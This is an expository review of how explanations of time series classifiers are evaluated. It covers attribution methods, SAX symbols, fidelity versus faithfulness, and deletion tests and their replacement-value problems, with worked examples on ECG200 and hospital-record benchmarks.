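# Evaluating explanations of time series classifiers: faithfulness, complexity and interpretability

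## Time series classifiers, their explanations and what is asked of them

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as readings from a heart monitor, a factory sensor or a satellite. A time series classifier is a program that assigns each sequence to one of a fixed set of classes. Many of the most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks or large ensembles, and nobody can tell by inspecting one why it chose a label. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, meaning accounts of what in the sequence led to the label. Explanations are harder to evaluate than predictions, which can be checked against the true label, because nobody usually knows how much each measurement mattered to the classifier. *TimeSAE* (2026), a paper on explaining such models, takes this difficulty as the starting point for its evaluation.

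The ECG200 dataset illustrates the task. It holds 200 electrocardiogram traces, each recording the electrical activity of one heartbeat at 96 instants. RDocumentation's *ecg200* lists 133 normal beats and 67 that show myocardial infarction (a heart attack). The standard split, which *TimePoint* (2025) lists, puts 100 traces in the training set and 100 in the test set. A classifier receives the 96 numbers in a trace and returns one of the two labels. A program that always answered "normal" would be right on 133 of the 200 traces, or about two thirds.

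Most people cannot say what any stretch of a plotted heartbeat means. In *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, a review of the field, Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) contrast this with a photograph of a rooster, where any viewer can see that an explanation highlighting the comb makes sense. Readers can likewise understand a highlighted word in a sentence. Points 40 to 47 of a heartbeat may mean something to a cardiologist but will mean nothing to most other readers. In the case of ECG200, whoever documented the data for RDocumentation could not even find out the unit of time between measurements.

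ECG200 belongs to the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled datasets from the University of California, Riverside. The archive began in 2002 with 16 datasets and had 128 by 2018, all univariate, with one measurement per instant. Each dataset is divided into fixed training and test sets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) defends this division as a way to make results exactly reproducible. In 2018, the University of East Anglia (UEA) released a companion archive of 30 multivariate datasets, in which each case has several channels, such as two electrocardiogram leads. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) enlarged the UEA archive to 133 problems and renamed it in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*. Many studies use only some of the datasets in these collections, and the selection can change their conclusions.

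### Forms of explanation

An attribution gives each time point or segment a score for its influence on the prediction, and software usually draws the scores as colours along the curve. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, the rates at which the classifier's output would change with each measurement. LIME, a widely used alternative, fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and uses that model's weights as scores. A point-by-point attribution for an ECG200 beat has 96 scores. Scoring whole segments gives the reader fewer things to look at. An explanation's abstraction level is the unit it is phrased in, whether point, segment, symbol or whole-class pattern. *L2GTX* (2026) favours units such as "a rising trend" or "a pronounced local maximum", arguing that people already think about curves in those terms.

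A shapelet is a short subsequence that helps distinguish one class from another. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Ye and Keogh. In a common version, a program finds a fixed set of shapelets in the training data, slides each one along a new series and records the smallest distance between them. An ordinary classifier then uses these distances to predict the class. To explain a prediction, the program draws each shapelet over the part of the series it fits best. Lee and colleagues object that the drawn shapelets often overlap and fit the individual series badly, and that the list of distances usually omits where the patterns occurred. Their method cuts each series into segments and trains a selector that keeps the informative ones and sets the rest to zero. Shapelets can also help explain a classifier that does not contain any, as in *ShapeX* (2025), which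 applies them after the classifier has been trained.

Other explanations consist of whole series. A prototype is a typical member of a class. A related explanation lists the training cases that the classifier treats as most similar to the new one. A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that receives a different label. For example, it might show that the classifier would have labelled a series "normal" if the dip after the main peak had been shallower. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) deals specifically with counterfactuals.

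Rules express an explanation as conditions. Fauvel, Masson and Fromont (2020), in *A Performance-Explainability Framework to Benchmark Machine Learning Methods*, give an invented example for a two-channel heart recording: if channel 1 goes above 1, and channel 2 stays above 0.15 while rising for a second, then the patient has a certain kind of atrial fibrillation. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) extracts rules from attributions. A set of rules, a small decision tree or a linear model can also serve as a surrogate, a simpler model that someone builds to imitate the classifier and reads in its place. Surrogates can be local, imitating the classifier near one input, as LIME's do, or global, imitating it on all inputs.

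### SAX and attention

Many of the symbolic explanations use Symbolic Aggregate approXimation (SAX), which turns a numeric series into a short string. *Experiencing SAX* (Lin, Keogh and colleagues, 2007) defines it in three steps. The first step normalises the series by subtracting its mean from each value and dividing by its standard deviation. For the invented series 4, 4, 5, 7, 9, 5, 4, 2, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. The second step averages the normalised values over equal windows, here of two points each. The third step assigns a letter to each average according to fixed breakpoints. For a four-letter alphabet, these are −0.67, 0 and 0.67, which divide a bell curve into four parts of equal area, so each letter should appear about equally often.

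| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 4, 4 | 5, 7 | 9, 5 | 4, 2 |
| Normalised | −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Letter | b | c | d | a |

The series becomes "bcda", where b means below the middle, c above it, d high and a low. In the example from Lin and colleagues, a series of 128 points becomes "baabccbc" with a three-letter alphabet. The string loses some detail. If the 9 and the 5 in the third window change places, the peak moves one step later but the string stays the same. The analyst chooses the window length and the alphabet size. In *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations*, Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues (2020) found a single setting too limiting and combined strings from many.

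Transformers, a type of neural network, use attention. For each position in the series, the network computes a set of weights over all positions and uses them to combine information from those positions into a new representation. The weights form the matrix softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K are learned transformations of the input and d is the dimension of K's vectors. The softmax function makes the entries in each row positive, with a sum of one. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of position j in the new representation of position i.

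Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, warn against taking a large entry in an attention matrix as a sign that measurement j mattered to the prediction, although their own methods depend on attention. A transformer has many such matrices, and there is no agreed way to combine them. With two layers of four attention heads, a 96-point heartbeat yields eight matrices of 9,216 entries each. From the second layer on, position j no longer stands for measurement j alone, because the first layer has already mixed in the others. The paper also cites earlier work in which researchers removed several heads from trained transformers without any loss of accuracy.

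### Faithfulness against readability

People want an explanation to be faithful and low in complexity, among other things, and these two properties conflict. Fauvel and colleagues describe faithfulness as how closely the explanation relates to what the model actually computes. Complexity, whether measured in segments, points or something else, should be low enough for a reader to understand the explanation. A copy of every weight in the network would be completely faithful but unreadable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model as well. A single highlighted point on the heartbeat is easy to read but may be the wrong point.

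A small, correct explanation may still be of no use to its reader. Rudin shows two saliency maps (attributions over the pixels of an image) for the same photograph, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may correctly show which region the network used, but neither shows how the network used it. Similarly, colouring a stretch of a heartbeat does not show whether the classifier responded to the curve's height, slope or timing there. Whether a given reader can use an explanation is therefore a separate question, which has to be tested with readers.

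### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Much confusion in this field comes from treating a good score on one comparison as a good score on another. The table below shows made-up predictions from three models for ten heartbeats, where N means normal and M means myocardial infarction.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct | Same as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
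| True label | N | N | N | N | N | N | M | M | M | M | | |
| Model A | M | M | N | N | N | N | M | M | M | M | 8 | |
| Model B | N | N | N | N | N | N | M | M | N | N | 8 | 6 |
| Model C | M | M | N | N | N | N | M | M | M | M | 8 | 10 |

All three models have an accuracy of 80%, but A and B label four beats out of ten differently, because A raises false alarms and B misses infarctions. If B were meant as a surrogate for A, its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same label as A, would be only 60%. This can't be inferred from B's accuracy.

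*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) derives a limit on such disagreement. With two classes, whenever two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed their combined number of errors. If the first model's error rate is R and the second's is at most R + ε, they can differ on at most 2R + ε of the inputs. The table reaches that limit, and real classifiers could too. In the figures of Dau and colleagues, plain nearest-neighbour classification mislabels 12% of the ECG200 test beats, so a second classifier with the same error rate could differ from it on up to 24 of the 100 beats. The limit falls as accuracy rises, and two models that are each 99% accurate can differ on at most 2% of inputs.

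Disagreement on this scale occurs in practice. On data about criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best model but contradicted it on over 17% of the people. For time series, the nearest evidence is from forecasting, where models predict values rather than classes. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports that on most datasets, at almost every combination of time step and forecast horizon, some pair of near-optimal models disagreed by more than half of the best model's error.

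Model C agrees with A on every beat, so its fidelity is 100%. But suppose that A responds to the height of the first peak and C to the depth of a later dip, and that in these ten beats a low peak always comes with a deep dip. Someone who used C to understand A would then identify the wrong part of the heartbeat. Rudin gives a more serious example, in which a surrogate for a model that predicts reoffending might give the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" and match nearly all the model's predictions, even though the model used only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. High fidelity shows that the labels agree but not which parts of the input the classifier uses, though low fidelity is still good evidence that a surrogate misrepresents the classifier.

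### Classifiers that are interpretable by design

Explanations such as LIME's are post-hoc, meaning that they are produced after training and from outside the classifier. Where the stakes are high, Rudin prefers models whose workings a person can follow directly. The explanation of such a model is faithful because it is the computation itself. A surrogate that matches the original classifier 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin does not consider that level of agreement a reason to trust it. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, but this claim is strongest for data whose features are naturally meaningful, such as a person's age or number of past crimes. Single values in a time series, such as the voltage at instant 37 of a heartbeat, have little meaning on their own.

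Early results for time series are mixed on whether readable classifiers can match the accuracy of deep networks. Fauvel and colleagues compared classifiers of multivariate series on 35 datasets, using published accuracies. Their readable classifier labels each series by its nearest neighbour in the training set under dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one series stretch in time to match another. It was significantly less accurate than MLSTM-FCN, a deep network they paired with the post-hoc attribution method SHAP. They graded faithfulness as "perfect" for the nearest-neighbour classifier and "imperfect" for MLSTM-FCN with SHAP. They based these grades on the type of method, since SHAP in their account relies on a surrogate, and not on a measurement of how far SHAP's scores were off. Le Nguyen and colleagues matched the accuracy of the deep networks of the time on the UCR archive with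 a linear model over SAX strings and similar symbols. The model adds up the weights of the strings to decide the label, so the weights accurately explain the decision.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as readable, even for the nearest-neighbour method. Fauvel and colleagues call it a white box because a user can look up the neighbour and see where the two series differ. Le Nguyen and colleagues say the neighbour gives no information about which parts of the series mattered. Theissler and colleagues left such methods out of their review because they judged dynamic time warping too complex.

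The general form of this objection comes from Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Fauvel and colleagues concede that a decision tree with a hundred levels is not easy to understand. The symbolic model of Le Nguyen and colleagues shows the problem on a smaller scale. In one example, the strings they print have weights between −0.014 and 0.014, so each contributes little, and a reader has to add up many of them to explain a label. The objection is consistent with Rudin's position, which calls for sparse models and notes that people can handle only about seven items at once. But even when a type of model is considered readable, it is still necessary to measure how much there is to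 read.

Explanations built into a model's design can also be unfaithful. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models designed to expose their internal structure and found that the resulting explanations had poor faithfulness, though they were proposing a competing design. Lee and colleagues make a similar complaint about SoftShape, a classifier that sorts segments into important and unimportant ones but uses both, so the important segments alone do not account for the label. Lee and colleagues' own selector avoids this problem by blanking out everything it rejects. However, the classifier still receives the positions of the blanks, and the pattern of kept and rejected segments can carry information about the class that the highlighted shapes do not show.

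## Deletion tests on trained classifiers

A deletion test checks an attribution by overwriting points in the input. If the classifier depends on the points that the attribution ranks highest, overwriting them should change the prediction a lot, and overwriting the lowest-ranked points should change it very little. The classifier stays the same and the tester needs no true labels, so the result is evidence about which parts of the input the classifier uses, which accuracy and fidelity cannot provide. However, a classifier built for heartbeats of 96 measurements always needs 96 numbers. The tester can therefore only replace a measurement, not remove it, and the result depends partly on the replacement value.

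### The deletion curve and its scores

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for a univariate series. The tester computes an attribution, sorts the points from highest score to lowest, and replaces the top point with a neutral value such as zero. The tester runs the classifier on the altered series and records its probability for the class in question. The next step replaces the second point as well, and so on for m steps. The recorded probabilities form a deletion curve. The tester then repeats this in the opposite order, starting with the least relevant point. The table shows made-up curves for one heartbeat.

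| Points replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Most relevant first | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The area over the curve is the average drop from the original probability. If the classifier gave the unaltered heartbeat a probability of 0.96, the area over the "most relevant first" curve is 0.96 − 0.49 = 0.47. Part of that drop may not reflect the points' relevance, because overwriting any four points might have lowered the probability somewhat.

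The degradation score separates them by averaging the difference between the two curves. It is DS = (1/m) Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ), where Lᵢ is the probability after i replacements starting from the least relevant point, and Mᵢ is the probability after i replacements starting from the most relevant. Here it is (0.25 + 0.44 + 0.50 + 0.50)/4 = 0.42. The score lies between −1 and 1. Zero means the order of deletion made no difference, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked points mattered more than the highest-ranked ones. Baer and colleagues credit Šimić and others with bringing this comparison to time series, in a version that gives extra weight to the early steps.

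To produce an insertion curve, the tester starts with a series made up entirely of replacement values, restores the original points from most to least relevant, and records how the probability rises. If both tests use the same replacement values, the input after restoring j of the N points is the same as the input after deleting the N − j least relevant points. The insertion curve is therefore the "least relevant first" deletion curve, continued to the last point and read backwards.

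Many papers report the change in prediction at a few fixed fractions deleted. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this change "comprehensiveness" when the top-ranked fraction is deleted and "sufficiency" when only that fraction is kept. Their results show that the order of two methods can depend on the fraction deleted. One of their classifiers predicts deaths from intensive-care records in MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. Deleting the top 10% of recorded events changed its prediction by 0.086 when their own method, TI-SAE, chose the events, and by 0.028 when Cluster-TCAV chose them. At 50%, the change was 0.107 for TI-SAE and 0.208 for Cluster-TCAV. Despite this reversal, the areas over the two curves were almost equal, at 0.102 and 0.099.

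### From images to time series

Samek and others devised the test for image classifiers, overwriting pixels in order of relevance. According to Baer and colleagues, Schlegel and others were the first to apply it to time series, in 2019. They tried four kinds of replacement, including zero and the mean, and measured how far average accuracy fell. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) sorts the replacements from that early work into a "point" group and a "time" group, and suggests a random ranking as the baseline.

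A fall in accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness because accuracy depends on the true labels. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that deleting a spurious pattern a classifier has learned can make it more accurate. Suppose an electrical artefact leads a classifier to label a healthy heartbeat as an infarction. A correct attribution would highlight the artefact, but deleting the artefact would correct the label and raise accuracy, so the attribution would score badly. Recording the classifier's own probability avoids this problem.

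Researchers still use accuracy. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) cut recordings into patches, delete the highest-ranked patches first and measure the area under the falling accuracy curve. A lower score is better. On motion data from smartphones, the attribution method GradientSHAP scored 0.411 and the ranking built into their own classifier scored 0.418. Both beat a random order. Two methods designed for time series, TimeX and TimeX++, did no better than random on this classifier.

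Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, widened the comparison to 16 replacement strategies and seven attribution methods. They used a convolutional network on FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices, three of the largest datasets in the UCR archive. Nine of the strategies change single points and seven change whole stretches. The replacement values include zero, the mean or extremes of the dataset, random values, and values chosen to lie above or below the normal range. Schlegel and Keim gradually lowered the threshold for deletion from the top 1% of attribution scores to the top 75% and noted when the predicted label changed. The fewer replacements needed to change the label, the more efficient the attribution is at locating the relevant points.

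According to Baer and colleagues, at most about 60% of the samples in most of these datasets changed label, whichever strategy was used. It is hard to interpret the samples that kept their label. The attributions may have been wrong, or the replacements may have been unsuitable. Counting label changes is also a coarse measure, since a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't change a two-class label.

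### The replacement value

Suppose an attribution ranks the 9 highest in the invented series 4, 4, 5, 7, 9, 5, 4, 2, whose mean is 5. The table shows what the classifier would receive under four replacement rules. The last column gives the Euclidean distance from the original series, one of the two distances that Schlegel and Keim record to measure how much a replacement alters the data.

| Replacement for the 9 | Altered series | Distance |
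|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4, 4, 5, 7, 0, 5, 4, 2 | 9 |
| Value from another series (here 3) | 4, 4, 5, 7, 3, 5, 4, 2 | 6 |
| Mean of the series | 4, 4, 5, 7, 5, 5, 4, 2 | 4 |
| Interpolation between neighbours | 4, 4, 5, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 | 3 |

Replacing the peak with zeros removes it but adds a sudden drop from 7 to 0. The output of a classifier that responds to sudden drops would change sharply, and the test would count that change as evidence for the attribution. Interpolation adds no such drop, but it leaves a lower peak in almost the same place, so the output of a classifier that detects peaks may not change at all. Random noise avoids a constant value, but it gives a different result on each draw and can put a jagged stretch into a smooth curve.

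Some of these rules are equivalent after normalisation. Once a series has a mean of zero, replacing a point with zero is the same as replacing it with the mean, so testing both rules adds no information. This probably explains why Jang and colleagues obtained identical scores under "zero" and "average" replacement for every method they compared on two UCR datasets, Wafer and Freezer.

No replacement value is neutral for every classifier. Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may have learned to associate a particular value, such as zero, with one of the classes. For example, a heartbeat classifier might associate a flat stretch at the average level with normal beats. Flattening the most important part of a normal beat could then raise the probability of "normal", even though the attribution had correctly identified that part. Flattening the same part of an abnormal beat would lower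 the probability of "abnormal", which is the result expected from a correct attribution. Baer and colleagues found that the test's results do differ between classes.

### Inputs outside the training range

Replacing thirty scattered points in a heartbeat with zeros produces a curve unlike any in the training data. The values may each be ordinary, but the combination never occurs in real heartbeats. If the prediction changes, it may be because the deleted points mattered or because the classifier behaves erratically on such inputs.

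A random ranking gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, because it contains no information about relevance. Yeo and colleagues deleted events from hospital records by removing the event, by replacing its value with the median for that variable in the training data, or by replacing it with the same patient's nearest other reading of that variable. On a classifier that sorts measurements into discrete bins, random deletion produced an area over the curve of 0.002 with the nearest reading, 0.006 with removal and 0.022 with the median. The median thus moved the predictions eleven times as far as the nearest reading did.

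The nearest reading is not necessarily the better choice. A patient's previous blood pressure is a realistic substitute largely because it is close to the current value, so it retains much of the information that the tester meant to delete. A median deletes more, but it may put an average value in the middle of a crisis. Yeo and colleagues prefer the nearest reading, which they consider the most clinically realistic of the three. That choice is reasonable for testing how the classifier responds to plausible patients, but less clearly so for testing what it would do without the measurement.

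Some researchers try to reduce this problem. *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (2023) builds its indicator on Schlegel's procedure. The indicator accounts for the correlation between the original and altered series, so that a large effect from a small alteration counts for more. Baer and colleagues describe work by Turbé and others, who include altered series in the training data so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the classifier. Training on altered series helps only if the classifier that people will use is trained the same way. Otherwise the tester has examined a different classifier from the one that needed explaining. The same objection applies to retraining a model after the deletion.

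*TimeSAE* deletes learned patterns instead of individual points. It learns a dictionary of patterns and a decoder that turns any combination of them back into a series. It switches off the relevant patterns and decodes the rest, which should look more like real data than a curve full of zeros. The score is the squared distance between the classifier's outputs for the original series and the decoded one. Because no decoder is perfect, this comparison counts any reconstruction error as an effect of the deletion. A fairer reference would be the series decoded with all its patterns switched on.

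### Neighbouring points with the same information

Consecutive measurements are usually similar, so a classifier can often get the same information from a deleted point's neighbours. Suppose a classifier gives "infarction" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of points 40 to 47 is above a threshold and 0.1 otherwise, and all eight are above it in a particular heartbeat. A perfect attribution ranks these eight points highest. Replacing them one by one with a low value leaves the probability at 0.9 for seven steps, then lowers it to 0.1 at the eighth. The area over the curve is only 0.8/8 = 0.1. If the tester stops after four points, the area is zero even though the attribution is perfect.

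In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built series of 150 steps, each with one pattern hidden in noise. They deleted steps one at a time by replacing them, until they had replaced as many as the pattern contained. Attributions for a level shift, where the curve jumps to a new height and stays there for a while, got low degradation scores. Baer and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods marked the edges of the shift rather than its full extent, and that deleting single steps inside it had little effect. Level shifts also scored fairly low when they compared the attributions with the known location of the pattern. For the other patterns, the class with the better attributions usually differed between the two evaluations.

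The obvious remedy for redundancy is to delete whole stretches of the series. In Schlegel and Keim's experiments, a stretch is a tenth of the series, or 50 points in FordA. In the invented example above, replacing all eight points at once would reveal the full drop of 0.8. However, the test can then no longer distinguish an attribution that marks the exact points from one that marks the general area. Replacing a long stretch with a constant also makes the series less like anything in the training data, which worsens the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

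### Effects that cancel

Some points in a series support a prediction and others count against it. Jang and colleagues argue that deleting both kinds together can hide the most important points. Suppose a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.60 and the effects of replacing points add up. Replacing point a lowers the probability by 0.30, replacing point b raises it by 0.30, and replacing either c or d lowers it by 0.05.

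| Top two points | Probability after one | Probability after two | Overall change | Cumulative change (CPD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.2 |
| c, d | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

An attribution that ranks a and b first correctly identifies the two points with the largest effects, but deleting both leaves the probability unchanged because their effects cancel. Deleting c and d produces a larger overall change, despite their smaller individual effects, because both move the probability in the same direction. Averaging the drop after each deletion only partly solves this problem, because the result depends on the order. Deleting a and then b gives an average drop of (0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.15, compared with 0.075 for c and d. Deleting b first raises the probability to 0.90 before it returns to 0.60, which gives an average drop of −0.15.

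Jang and colleagues propose an alternative, the Cumulative Prediction Difference, CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁. F is the list of class probabilities, xₖ is the series after k points have been replaced, from highest to lowest absolute attribution, and the double bars sum the absolute differences over all classes. With two classes, a change of 0.30 in one probability means an equal and opposite change in the other, so the steps for a and b each contribute 0.60. Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP) uses the same sum but starts with the points of lowest absolute attribution. A good attribution should have a high CPD and a low CPP.

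Jang and colleagues tested the argument on a recurrent network that predicts patient deaths using data from the hospital database MIMIC-III. Integrated Gradients (IG) is an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline series, usually all zeros, to the actual one. Its scores can be positive or negative, so a tester can rank them by signed value or by absolute value. Jang and colleagues' method, TIMING, modifies IG by holding random segments of the series at their original values along the path.

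| Method | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, signs kept | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| IG, absolute size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

IG beat three newer methods on the older measure when its scores were sorted with their signs kept. Sorting them by absolute size made IG's result ordinary on that measure but much better on CPD. The two measures disagreed more when Jang and colleagues masked 20% of the points. ContraLSP then left 92.1% of predictions unchanged, the fewest of the 14 methods, but also had the lowest CPD. They attribute such results to some methods' tendency to give zero importance to points that count against the prediction. In their CPP test, deleting the points that Extrmask and ContraLSP had ranked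 as unimportant changed the predictions considerably.

The argument against simultaneous deletion is sound, but CPD also has weaknesses. It can never be smaller than the overall change in the probabilities, and it exceeds that change whenever the probabilities move back and forth. Some of that movement may come from points with opposing effects and some from the classifier behaving erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and CPD counts both as evidence of importance. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method could inflate its score by alternating positive and negative points, and ask that nobody use the signs in this way. TIMING also scores only slightly higher than plain IG on MIMIC-III (0.366 against 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021), though its lead is much larger on Boiler, a dataset of sensor readings (1.578 against 0.752).

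### How far the rankings move

Changing the replacement rule can change which method scores higher. In another experiment on MIMIC-III, Jang and colleagues computed CPD with both average and zero replacement. GradientSHAP scored above IG with averages (0.250 against 0.243) but below it with zeros (0.522 against 0.549). TIMING tied with GradientSHAP with averages and had the highest score, 0.597, with zeros. At the bottom of the table, TimeX++ scored below ContraLSP with averages (0.017 against 0.048) but above it with zeros (0.074 against 0.051).

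Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, found the same kind of instability on heartbeats from the UCR dataset ECG5000. Their score, AUC-PALM, distorts points instead of deleting them. It shifts each point up or down at random, by an amount proportional to the point's attribution and to the height of a reference curve there. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy lost as the distortion increases step by step, and a larger area means a better attribution. The reference curve can be the heartbeat itself or a prototype, here an average heartbeat of the same or the opposite class.

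For normal heartbeats, LIME beat SHAP by 0.413 to 0.398 when the reference was the heartbeat itself. SHAP won by 0.461 to 0.399 when the reference was the prototype of the opposite class, and both scored 0.403 with the prototype of the same class. Mozolewski and colleagues recommend the settings that separate the methods most clearly, and therefore prefer SHAP. A wide gap makes a ranking easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is right, because a biased replacement could also produce a wide gap. The study covers one dataset and one classifier, and its score depends on the true labels.

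The largest shifts appear in data from Yeo and colleagues, who ran their full comparison under all three rules. The table gives the area over the curve for STraTS, one of their five classifiers, averaged over three prediction tasks and two hospital databases.

| Method | Nearest reading | Removal | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSR | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| IG | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| DynaMask | 0.034 | 0.252 | 0.076 |
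| TimeSHAP | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.087 |
| TI-SAE | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| Random order | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.025 |

DynaMask's score is more than seven times as high with removal as with the nearest reading. It is half of TSR's score with the nearest reading and two and a half times TSR's score with removal. The bootstrap standard deviations are 0.004 or less, so sampling error cannot explain these differences. The paper's main result also depends on the rule. With the nearest reading, which Yeo and colleagues chose as their primary rule, TI-SAE has the highest score on four of the five classifiers. It leads on two with removal and on one with the median, where its margin over IG is only 0.001.

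Part of the movement comes from the explanations themselves. DynaMask searches for a mask by trying out replacements, and Yeo and colleagues adapted that search to each rule. TimeSHAP also handles missing values according to the rule in use. IG gives the same attribution under all three rules, but it needs a baseline, and Yeo and colleagues chose the median because it produced better scores. IG then had the highest score on three of the five classifiers when the test also used the median, and on none under the other two rules. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, IG started from a baseline of zero and overtook GradientSHAP when the replacement was zero. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an attribution method does best when the test represents missing measurements the same way the method does.

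Most of the classifiers for these hospital records accept a list of events of any length, so a tester can remove an event. A classifier for ECG200, a UCR dataset, requires all 96 values, so the removal column has no equivalent there. The other two rules do have equivalents, but they also give conflicting rankings. TimeSHAP ranks below DynaMask with the nearest reading and above it with the median.

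Some researchers average the scores over several replacement rules so that the result depends less on any one of them. For STraTS, the averages would be 0.121 for DynaMask, 0.092 for TSR and 0.089 for IG. DynaMask would come first because of a single very high score, although it is third under one of the rules and fourth under another. Reporting the score for each rule, along with the score for a random order, would let readers see such disagreements.

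## Synthetic data with known answers

A deletion test cannot show which points an attribution should have scored highest, because nobody knows which measurements in a real heartbeat mattered to the classifier. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the data themselves. They generate background noise, add a pattern that differs by class at a known location, and train a classifier on the result. The pattern's location is the ground truth, so a good attribution for this classifier should give the points there the highest scores.

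Baer and colleagues write each series as x = n + f, where n is the noise and f is a pattern that is zero outside its window. The test needs no replacement value, so it avoids many of the problems with deletion. But it compares the attribution with the data, not with the classifier, so it is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier uses the planted pattern. Most criticism of the method concerns that assumption.

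### Precision, recall and the pattern's share of the series

Suppose a pattern fills four points of a ten-point series, and we highlight every point whose attribution exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of highlighted points that lie in the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern's four points that are highlighted. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

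| Threshold | Points highlighted | Of these, in the pattern | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Low | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) summarizes all thresholds in one number. In this example, joining the points with straight lines and starting at a precision of 1 gives an area of 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.125 = 0.825.

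Because the pattern fills 40% of the series, a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.4 at every threshold, and so an AUC-PR of about 0.4. If the pattern filled 10%, a random ranking would get about 0.1. Baer and colleagues correct for this with AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − p)/(1 − p), where p is the pattern's share of the series. In the example, this gives (0.825 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.71. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than random, and 1 means that every point in the pattern ranks above every point outside it.

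In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues add up attribution scores instead of counting points. If an explanation highlights one point inside the pattern with a score of 0.8 and two outside it with scores of 0.1 each, the ordinary precision is 1/3, but the weighted precision is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8. They weighted points by score because scores fell roughly exponentially with rank, so points with adjacent ranks could have very different scores.

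### Boxes planted in multivariate noise

Ismail and colleagues built 70 two-class datasets of series with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They combined seven kinds of background, such as plain noise and noisy sine waves, with ten layouts of the planted region. In the simplest layout, the region is a fixed box in the middle, where they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. In other layouts, the box moved from series to series, covered less than a tenth of the values, or was confined to a few channels or time steps. They then applied ten attribution methods to recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks with an accuracy above 95%.

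The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right channels within them. If one channel scored highly at some instant, almost all the others did too. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did, and the methods often did little better than random scores. The attributions were much clearer in a few examples where Ismail and colleagues presented the same data as one long channel or as an image, so their negative result may not extend to univariate data such as ECG200.

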